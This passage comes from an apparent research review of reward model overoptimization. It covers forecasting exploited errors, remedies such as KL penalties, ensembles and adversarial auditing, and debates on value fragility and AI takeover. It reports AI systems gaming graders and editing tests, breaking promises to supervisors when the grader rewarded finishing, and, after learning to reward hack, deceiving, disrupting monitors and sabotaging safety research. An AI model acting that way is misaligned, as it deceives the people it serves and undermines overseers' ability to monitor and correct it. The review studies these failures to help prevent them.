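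Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation, and in all 12 the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in 6 of the 12, and from the policy's initial frequency alone in 2. These runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. However, the researchers recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine of those predictions were correct.

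Exposure was less useful for predicting what happened later. In the run just described, the second pattern began to spread ten steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In all six runs where another pattern spread later, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

Under a KL penalty, the most common error in the optimal policy can change as the penalty weakens. Suppose error pattern A makes up 2% of the initial outputs and scores 3, while pattern B makes up 0.5% and scores 4. With a penalty of strength β, the ratio of A to B in the optimal policy is 4·exp(−1/β). At β = 1, A is about 1.5 times as common as B, but at β = 0.5, where optimization is stronger, B is nearly twice as common as A because of its higher score. Someone who correctly forecasts the first error to appear may therefore be wrong about which error dominates later.

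Lyu and colleagues added examples of the 14 patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because the errors were otherwise too rare to study. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy fitted any of the patterns, and control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

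Because the judges were learned, the result is more relevant to reward models than tests with programmed rewards are. But the forecast ranks a list of errors that someone else had already published, and such lists go out of date. A newer Qwen judge accepted only one of the 14 patterns more than about 3% of the time, and a still newer one accepted none of them more than 1.5% of the time. The newer judges may still have flaws, but any serious ones are probably not on the list.

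### Estimating errors too rare to see

Exposure depends on an error's initial frequency, which is hard to measure before the error has appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate rare risks from a small sample of prompts. Most prompts that fail to produce a bad output would still produce one occasionally, so each prompt has some probability p of producing one. The researchers measure p for every prompt in the sample and use the largest values to predict how large p will get in a much bigger set.

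They first convert each probability to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. For high scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The highest score among n prompts is roughly the one that a share 1/n of prompts exceed, so setting log(1/n) = aψ + b gives

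ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints log n − b, but the line it starts from gives log n + b.) Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The factor is then 5/6, and the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have about a one-in-3,000 chance.

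Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted probability for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Because each forecast depends on ten values, results can vary a lot from one sample to another.

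The method extrapolates a long way, but only for a behavior the researchers defined in advance. It also involves no learned or programmed reward, because the model stays fixed and only the number of prompts grows. It could help a developer estimate how often an initial policy makes a suspected error, but the formula doesn't cover how reinforcement learning then changes the policy's probabilities.

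### What the policy can explain

Beigi and colleagues looked for an early signal of hacking in the model being trained. They asked it about hacked programs during training, and its ability to explain the hacks rose about 40 steps before it began hacking regularly. They also tested whether the signal could show which hack was coming. Near step 180, when the model was already hacking, they made copies of it and continued training each copy with two of the three loopholes closed. Within 60 steps, 85–91% of each copy's hacks used the loophole that was still open. Each copy's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole rose.

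The signal also detected a risk that the model's behavior no longer showed. When the researchers rewarded another copy according to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain about as many of the hacked programs. After they brought back the incomplete tests, the copy returned to regular hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Asking the model directly revealed more of its understanding of loopholes than reading its reasoning did. About a third of the understanding it showed when questioned was missing from what it wrote while solving problems.

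These are forecasts of known errors with a programmed reward, and a model can describe a gap in a set of tests fairly easily. If a policy drifts toward longer answers or more confident claims because a reward model scores them higher, it may never be able to explain why they score well, so asking it the same questions might give no warning.

### Errors nobody has named

Some researchers have searched reward models for errors without starting from a fixed list of what to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's preferences on 50 pairs of responses, tested them by changing the responses, and identified six possible weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found new biases toward the styles of particular models and toward the order of answers, as well as the familiar ones involving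 length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Such searches can find errors that nobody suspected, but forecasting would also require predicting which of those errors a policy will learn.

Wang and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to forecast these errors, even with a gold reward available. They collected 228 pairs of responses, some from best-of-n sampling and others from reinforcement learning, that had nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards. They then had a language model describe how the responses in each pair differed. Grouping the descriptions produced five main candidate sources of error: structured formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, lists of outside resources, and disclaimers.

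Formatting did matter under the Qwen reward model. Concluding summaries were mostly a false alarm, because removing them usually lowered gold reward more than proxy reward. The search missed the invented details entirely, since its prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist. The lists of outside resources may have come from the Llama reward model's preference for telling people to look things up, but they explained only about 5% of the growth in the gap. The researchers didn't learn how much the policies invented details or avoided questions until they wrote questions to test for it.

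## Do the known remedies remove hidden errors or postpone them?

Developers can't reliably predict which errors a policy will learn to exploit, so most remedies for overoptimization have to work without knowing the errors in advance. Some limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, and others change the scores. Correcting the reward model lets a developer optimize harder without harm. If a remedy only keeps the policy away from outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, the error remains, and the policy can exploit it when someone weakens the limit.

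### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the usual limit. During training, the reward for an output A becomes

proxy reward − β · log(π(A)/π₀(A))

where π and π₀ are again the optimized and initial policies. The penalty is large when the policy has made an output much more probable than it was, whether or not the reward model scores that output correctly.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of different strengths. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as stopping an unpenalized run early would have done. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward without measurably raising gold reward, so the gap between the two grew.

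The researchers cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). PPO also discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but the researchers didn't know why.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. It periodically resets the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), so after i rounds the ideal policy is the same as under a penalty of β/i measured from the initial policy. In practice, the resets gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward than weakening the penalty on that schedule, which did better than a fixed penalty. The path a policy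 takes can therefore matter as well as its distance from the initial policy. The researchers think the resets keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores accurately, which would again avoid the error without correcting it.

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also reduce performance. When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model with a quarter of the labels flipped, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL limit as a last resort that "does not repair the proxy itself" and notes that some recent large-scale training runs omit it.

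Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how quickly the error returns when the penalty weakens. In the ideal policy, overrating an output by e points multiplies its weight by exp(e/β), so halving β squares that factor. (When the errors are heavy-tailed, even a strict KL limit may not help.)

### Knowing where to stop

Since proxy reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall, early stopping needs gold scores from people or from a better judge.

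A developer with gold scores for some of the initial policy's outputs can estimate the best penalty before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the ideal policy's gain in gold reward is

Cov(gold reward, w), where w = exp(proxy/β) / (average of exp(proxy/β))

The covariance is over the initial policy's outputs, and w is the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies an output's probability. One set of scored outputs therefore gives the gain for every β. When the researchers estimated proxy gains this way, fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt were usually enough. Weak penalties needed more because a few high-scoring outputs then dominate the average. The policies they trained with PPO fell well short of the ideal policy, so the estimate may not match a real training run.

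Khalaf and colleagues tune best-of-n sampling in a similar way, using the turning-point condition described earlier. They also tune a softer version, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(s · score). At s = 0 the choice is random, and at very large s it is ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces proxy scores with ranks between 0 and 1, then searches for the s at which

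Cov(gold reward, proxy rank) = 0

among the selected outputs. At that point, the higher-ranked outputs among those selected are no longer better on average, so favoring them more strongly brings no further gain.

HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws a random number of outputs (one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ) and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy's at the same average proxy reward. A developer can therefore use this method to imitate policies trained with different KL penalties without training them.

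In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. In other tests, some trained proxies conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the best setting for them was s = 0, which ignores the reward model.

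Tuning makes the best use of a faulty reward model but doesn't change how it ranks outputs. The loss from stopping early can still be small. In the earlier example, where the reward model scores an answer by its length L and true quality is L − L²/4, stopping at n = 30 gives an average quality of 0.94 out of a possible 1.

### Several reward models at once

Suppose that reward model i scores an output as

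score = true quality + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the reward models share and eᵢ is specific to one of them. If the specific errors are independent, averaging five reward models shrinks them by about 55%, since their typical size falls with the square root of the number of models. The shared error b stays the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for the optimized policy. As the number k of reward models grows, its gold reward approaches the result of optimizing the shared average, with a difference that shrinks like 1/√k. That equals the result of optimizing true quality only if b is zero.

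Coste and colleagues combined five reward models by taking the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The models had the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty led to no overoptimization. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Final gold reward was higher than with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model had needed a KL penalty 20 times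 as large.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained reward models on human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models built on different pretrained networks scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant answers.

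| Reward used for best-of-n on summaries | Win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, judged these wins. Under reinforcement learning, its scores still fell in some runs as the policy moved further from its starting point, most often with single reward models and least often with groups whose members had different pretraining. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more decline, so the larger reward model had apparently failed to detect some of the damage.

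### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also counted features of the outputs. In the human comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against five reward models with different pretraining, about half of the answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. Combining the reward models didn't prevent any of these changes, because all of the models gave higher scores to outputs with these features.

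The length example shows why. Suppose five reward models learn from ordinary answers, and each scores length as L times a slope close to 1. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented value), then at L = 4:

| Score | Value at L = 4 |
|---|---|
| True quality | 0 |
| Average of the five | 4.00 |
| Average minus half the variance | 3.98 |
| Lowest of the five, typically | 3.77 |

All three combined scores are far too high and still rise with length. The reward models reward length by slightly different amounts, but none has learned that too much is bad. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

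The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Coste and colleagues evaluated their policies with a single gold reward model, which would not penalize an error it shared with the proxies. Their results are good evidence that an ensemble can correct errors specific to individual members, but neither study suggests that it corrects errors all the members share.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

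Another remedy is to distrust high scores for outputs unlike the ones the reward model knows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the initial policy's outputs, and let C be the average of π(A)/π₀(A) over the outputs of some better policy π. For every selection method, there are cases in which its gold reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

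¼ · √(C · ε²)

A policy that produces only the best 1% of the initial policy's outputs has C = 100. With ε = 0.1, the shortfall in the worst case is at least 0.25, a large loss if rewards run from 0 to 1. A selection method can use the reward model's scores more carefully, but it can't recover information they don't contain.

Huang and colleagues' method achieves the best guarantee this limit allows, up to constant factors. It draws many outputs and randomly accepts or rejects each one, so that the accepted outputs follow the ideal policy under a different penalty, based on the χ² divergence. If the penalty is β/2 times the average of (π/π₀)² over the initial policy's outputs, the ideal policy multiplies an output's probability by

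(r − c)/β, or by zero if r is below c

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

In the earlier example, one answer in 10,000 relies on an invented source and scores g points above all the others. At β = g/10, these answers grow to 69% of the policy's outputs under the KL penalty but only 0.1% under the χ² penalty. The χ² penalty does not remove the error, though, because these answers still take over completely once β falls to g/10,000. It also holds back rare outputs that really are excellent.

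On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy with Huang and colleagues' method did not fall, because beyond a certain n the method stopped selecting outputs with ever higher proxy rewards. However, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that the method had trouble beating best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and consider it too conservative.

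Yu and colleagues adjust the score of each output instead:

1. They take a trained reward model and record the internal features it computes for each answer.
2. They train a small second network to predict those features on typical answers from the policy.
3. For a new answer, they measure how far the prediction is from the actual features. A large error suggests that the answer is unfamiliar.
4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

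The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the second network trained only on GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model and familiarity | Familiarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but the last column raises doubt about whether it corrected the reward model. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. On GSM8K, the reward model added less than one percentage point. Some of the penalty's benefit may also have come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

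The second network also needs to be imperfect. Versions that predicted the features more accurately usually did worse at selecting answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers.

Penalties for unfamiliar outputs are better suited to errors like the high-scoring gibberish than to flattery or jargon. If a policy already flatters people in a third of its answers, flattery is familiar, so the penalty would do little to discourage it.

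### Fresh comparisons

A developer can also collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's outputs, train a new reward model, and continue. This corrects scores where the policy has found errors. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. (Here β is again the fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty.) A single run over distance d earns d(α − β log d). If the developer instead covers the same distance in k rounds, each of length d/k, one round earns

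(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

and all k rounds together earn

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from relabelling is therefore βd log k. It doesn't affect α, so it leaves any shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

The formula assumes that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The first assumption requires each new reward model to be as reliable near the current policy as the first one was near the initial policy. This may fail because later outputs can be harder to judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries, labelers agreed with each other less often on the optimized policy's outputs.

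Under these assumptions, k rounds multiply both the distance to the turning point and the gold reward there by k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at 20 nats with a gold reward of 1.8, and four rounds would peak at 321 nats with a gold reward of 7.2. For any fixed distance, the predicted reward grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum k, because their formula should break down at very short distances.

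In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. After the first round alone, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When training restarted from the initial policy each round, gold reward after the fourth round stayed positive at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

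The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy each round. This also quadrupled the data, which would help by itself. But training on only the newest comparisons helped too, with no more data than in the first round, so it matters that the comparisons cover what the policy now writes.

Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues' formula describes, did much worse. With comparisons sampled from all rounds, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model didn't undo the damage, partly because the policy's outputs had become less varied, which left less for training to learn from. This isn't a fair test of the formula, because the experiment's rounds ran past the turning point. But it does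 suggest that a developer should relabel before the policy overoptimizes, which again requires knowing when to stop.

### Looking for exploits on purpose

A developer can train a second policy to look for errors in the reward model instead of waiting for the main policy to find them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this and compared several remedies in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (not the earlier paper on loopholes in code tests). One policy, the hacker, learned to get high scores without detection. A classifier, the auditor, learned to recognize the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal features. The researchers then trained a new policy and reduced its reward whenever the auditor flagged a likely exploit. As an alternative, they retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers.

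The results are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Gaming means passing visible code tests by tricks such as hardcoding the expected answers.

| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO with several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
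| PPO with the retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

No remedy brought any of the three back to its starting level. Retraining the reward model reversed 73% of the rise in sycophancy, compared with 41% for the KL penalty, which also lowered helpfulness from 79.2 to 70.1. The auditor did best, but it leaves the reward model's errors in place and blocks only what it detects. It was also trained on good answers that the researchers had checked for accuracy, which gave it information that the original comparisons lacked.

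### Errors the judges can't see

Relabelling works when judges recognize that a highly scored output is bad, because they then prefer something else and the next reward model learns to score the output lower. If they miss the problem, they choose the bad output again, and the new comparisons reinforce the error. Collecting more comparisons then makes the reward model match the judges' preferences more closely, including their mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that alternately retrained policies and evaluators can end up with the same blind spots.

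In the length example, a judge who rates answers at their true value, L − L²/4, would eventually teach the reward model that the ideal length is L = 2, where quality is 1. The earlier judge, who penalizes excess length half as much and rates answers at L − L²/8, would teach it that the ideal length is L = 4. A policy optimized hard against that reward model would get this judge's highest possible rating, 2, but its true quality would be 0. Stopping optimization against the original reward model at n = 30, with no relabelling, gives a true quality of 0.94.

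## What does this show about errors in an AI's own values?

A reward model only scores outputs, and its developers can replace it. Many people worry more about an AI system that makes its own plans and acts on values that training got slightly wrong. The overoptimization experiments look like a small, measurable version of that danger. How much we can learn from them depends on whether such a system would search for errors in its own values the way an optimizer finds errors in a reward model.

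### The argument from analogy

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that leaving out a single part of human values could make the future almost worthless. For example, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

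The essay *Goodhart's Curse* describes how optimization could turn small errors into large ones. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one the chooser has overestimated. Suppose an agent picks whichever of ten actions it estimates to be worth the most. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100. The estimates are unbiased, but the agent picks a losing action about 90% of the time. On average, it expects to gain about $99 and actually loses about $17.

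An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were could correct for this. Yudkowsky replies that the agent's beliefs about the noise could also contain errors, and that a wide enough search would find those errors instead.

Together, the two essays suggest an argument in four steps:

1. Training gives an AI values that differ slightly from the ones its developers intended.
2. While the AI has little power, the difference does little harm, so it is easy to miss.
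3. A more powerful AI chooses from many more options, and the ones it rates highest tend to be ones that its values overrate.
4. Some of those options are disastrous by the standard the developers intended.

The experiments support much of this argument for scoring functions. The reward models all had errors, some errors did no visible harm under light optimization, and stronger optimization often pushed outputs toward them. The experiments provide much less evidence about disaster, since the worst results were failures such as bad summaries, evasive answers and invented facts. The experimenters also varied the number of samples or training steps far more than the policy's ability. When Gao and colleagues used a larger policy, the point where more optimization began to make outputs worse hardly moved.

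### When is a small error dangerous?

Some small errors stay small however hard an AI optimizes. Let V be the intended value of an option and U the AI's rating of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the option the AI rates highest and b is the option that is really best, then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If an AI's error in valuing any option is at most ε, its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one, even if it searches every option. The argument that optimization makes hidden errors harmful therefore depends on errors that are small in ordinary situations but large elsewhere. Reward models have such errors, as when gibberish scored far above GPT-5's answers.

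The kind of error matters too. Suppose a future's true value is 2√(xy), where x is the share of resources devoted to novelty and y is the share devoted to pleasure. An even split is best. An AI that gives novelty weight w maximizes x^w · y^(1−w), so it devotes a share w to novelty.

| AI's weight on novelty | True value of the future it creates |
|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 1.00 |
| 45% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
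| 1% | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0 |

Here, an AI that optimizes perfectly still achieves almost all of the possible value if the weight is slightly wrong, but none of it if novelty is left out. Yudkowsky's examples are all omissions, so they don't establish that slightly wrong weights would ruin the future.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses "value fragility" for the more general claim that even slightly different values tend to produce importantly different results under extreme optimization. Carlsmith distinguishes what a superintelligence would do with the world after taking it over from whether it would try to take over at all. Whether it would try depends partly on how easily it could succeed, which overoptimization curves don't measure.

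Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He gives one case where it doesn't apply, essentially the case of bell-shaped noise that Gao and colleagues analyzed.

### Would the AI search for its own errors?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption that a trained AI would try to get a high score. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to determine how to change the network. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot might later work out what the button does. But training has never strengthened any plan to press it, and a robot that cares about putting trash away would have a reason not to, because pressing it could turn the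 robot into one that only wants to press buttons.

Turner argues, against a common objection, that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without making this people's main goal. Training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself.

Turner makes a related point about how an agent judges its own plans, using two imaginary schoolchildren. One wants to do whatever their mother would rate as hard work, so to this child a plan that fools her is as good as working. The other wants to work hard. This second child also compares plans and can misjudge them, but doesn't want a plan that only looks like hard work.

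If Turner is right, exploitable inputs matter only when something searches for them. In best-of-n sampling, the selection procedure searches for them, and in reinforcement learning the training algorithm does. Neither kind of experiment shows that the finished policy looks for inputs that the reward model overrates. An agent that considers three plans and picks the best would be very unlikely to come across the equivalent of high-scoring gibberish.

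One reply is that small choices add up. Picking the best of three options moves an agent's behavior by at most 0.43 nats, but doing so at each of 100 successive steps could move it by 43 nats. A single best-of-n choice would need about 16 billion billion samples to move it that far. The comparison is rough, because making a series of small choices differs from searching over complete plans. Another reply is that training may already have made the agent more likely to generate the overrated options.

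Another reply is that a policy can learn an error without caring about reward. When Wang and colleagues' policies learned to invent details, the training algorithm did the search for high-scoring behavior, and the policies only acquired the habit. Turner's argument is about what a trained agent wants, so it doesn't rule out bad habits or wrong values that training instills directly.

Reward may also fail to determine what the agent comes to want. Suppose that "the person pressed thumbs-up" and "the person was happy" were always true together during training. An AI that valued either would have received the same rewards, and both ideas are simple for a system that understands people. Turner expected agents to develop values other than reward before they learned what reward was. He has since dropped this argument for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning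 begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that mainly pursues reward.

### Does access to the network make control easy?

Belrose and Pope are more optimistic in "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes (2023) quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that most children grow up to be reasonably kind even though parents can influence their brains only from outside, whereas AI developers can see and adjust every weight in a network. They expect gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, to dismantle the circuitry behind any secret plot and reuse it for something that improves performance. Developers can also repeat a test as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time.

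The reward-model experiments suggest a limit to the first advantage. Gradient descent improves performance as measured by the reward, which is how Wang and colleagues' policies came to invent more details. Being able to adjust every weight lets developers optimize for a score precisely, but it doesn't correct errors in the score.

Byrnes says many of the essay's claims seem plausible for AI trained like current language models, but objects that they may not apply to other designs. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. An AI that kept learning as people do would also change with every experience, so developers couldn't repeat a test on the same system. Belrose replied that the essay's arguments don't require AI to resemble a language model, as long as developers align it by optimizing the network directly.

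Byrnes is also pessimistic because someone may build a dangerous AI even if a safe method exists. This could happen even if every reward model were perfect.

### Do models learn to pursue the score?

It's hard to tell from ordinary behavior whether a model wants to satisfy its grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model acts just like one that wants what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

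The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's automated grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users preferred ordinary loops. The other version said the opposite. Both copies then wrote code. If R is the share of programs that used comprehensions, the measure is

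gap = logit R(grader prefers them) − logit R(users prefer them)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader over users. The documents had to describe a conflict because, when they described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. But on three of the four coding tests, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its preference only weakly.

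They then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

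In a further test, of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from these rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
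|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% figure is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any of the documents. The large change came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would score well. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

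Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the gpt-oss-120b version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi K2.5 version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to their graders in general.

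The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and if a model doesn't respond to the documents, the reason may be that they failed to change its beliefs. The result is weak evidence of what a finished, safety-trained model would do.

The study by Højmark and colleagues also doesn't settle the dispute with Turner. They call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader change its behavior, whatever its deeper reason. Turner's "reward optimizer" would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and the study didn't offer that choice. But the study is evidence against expecting a trained policy to ignore its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation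 of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

### Can learned cheating spread?

In the study of o3, a model could favor the grader's preference on something as harmless as quotation marks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found broader effects in 2025. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack sharply increased other bad behavior, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. RLHF removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

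In Anthropic's study, a model rewarded for beating a flawed score also learned to do harmful things in other situations. This is a different kind of error from padding answers because a reward model scores long ones higher, since a policy that pads has learned roughly what the reward model rewarded. A curve of gold reward on the training tasks wouldn't measure the harm in other situations.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This was more successful at preventing the wider misbehavior, although Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why it works and have found gaps in it. If permission alone makes a difference, the spread can't be an automatic result of rewarding certain outputs. The model may learn a different lesson from cheating when it believes cheating is forbidden. The result is good evidence that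 flaws in a score can lead to wider misbehavior, but not that every flaw does. Goblins, for example, spread to other conversations without any sign of sabotage.

### Correcting a slightly wrong AI later

A developer might accept small errors and plan to fix them as they appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result gives this plan some support, as long as the AI changes the world slowly compared with the pace of corrections. The overoptimization experiments also give it some support, since quality usually improved at first and an experimenter could go back to an earlier policy.

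Experimenters generally found the point where gold reward peaks by optimizing past it. In the earlier best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at about n = 1,400. If measurements are too noisy to detect a drop smaller than 0.05, the developer won't see the decline until about n = 22,000. That delay hardly matters when the result is a slightly worse answer that nobody has to use, but it matters a great deal if the first visible failure is irreversible. The agents that Pan and colleagues studied sometimes switched abruptly to a harmful strategy, with no gradual decline beforehand.

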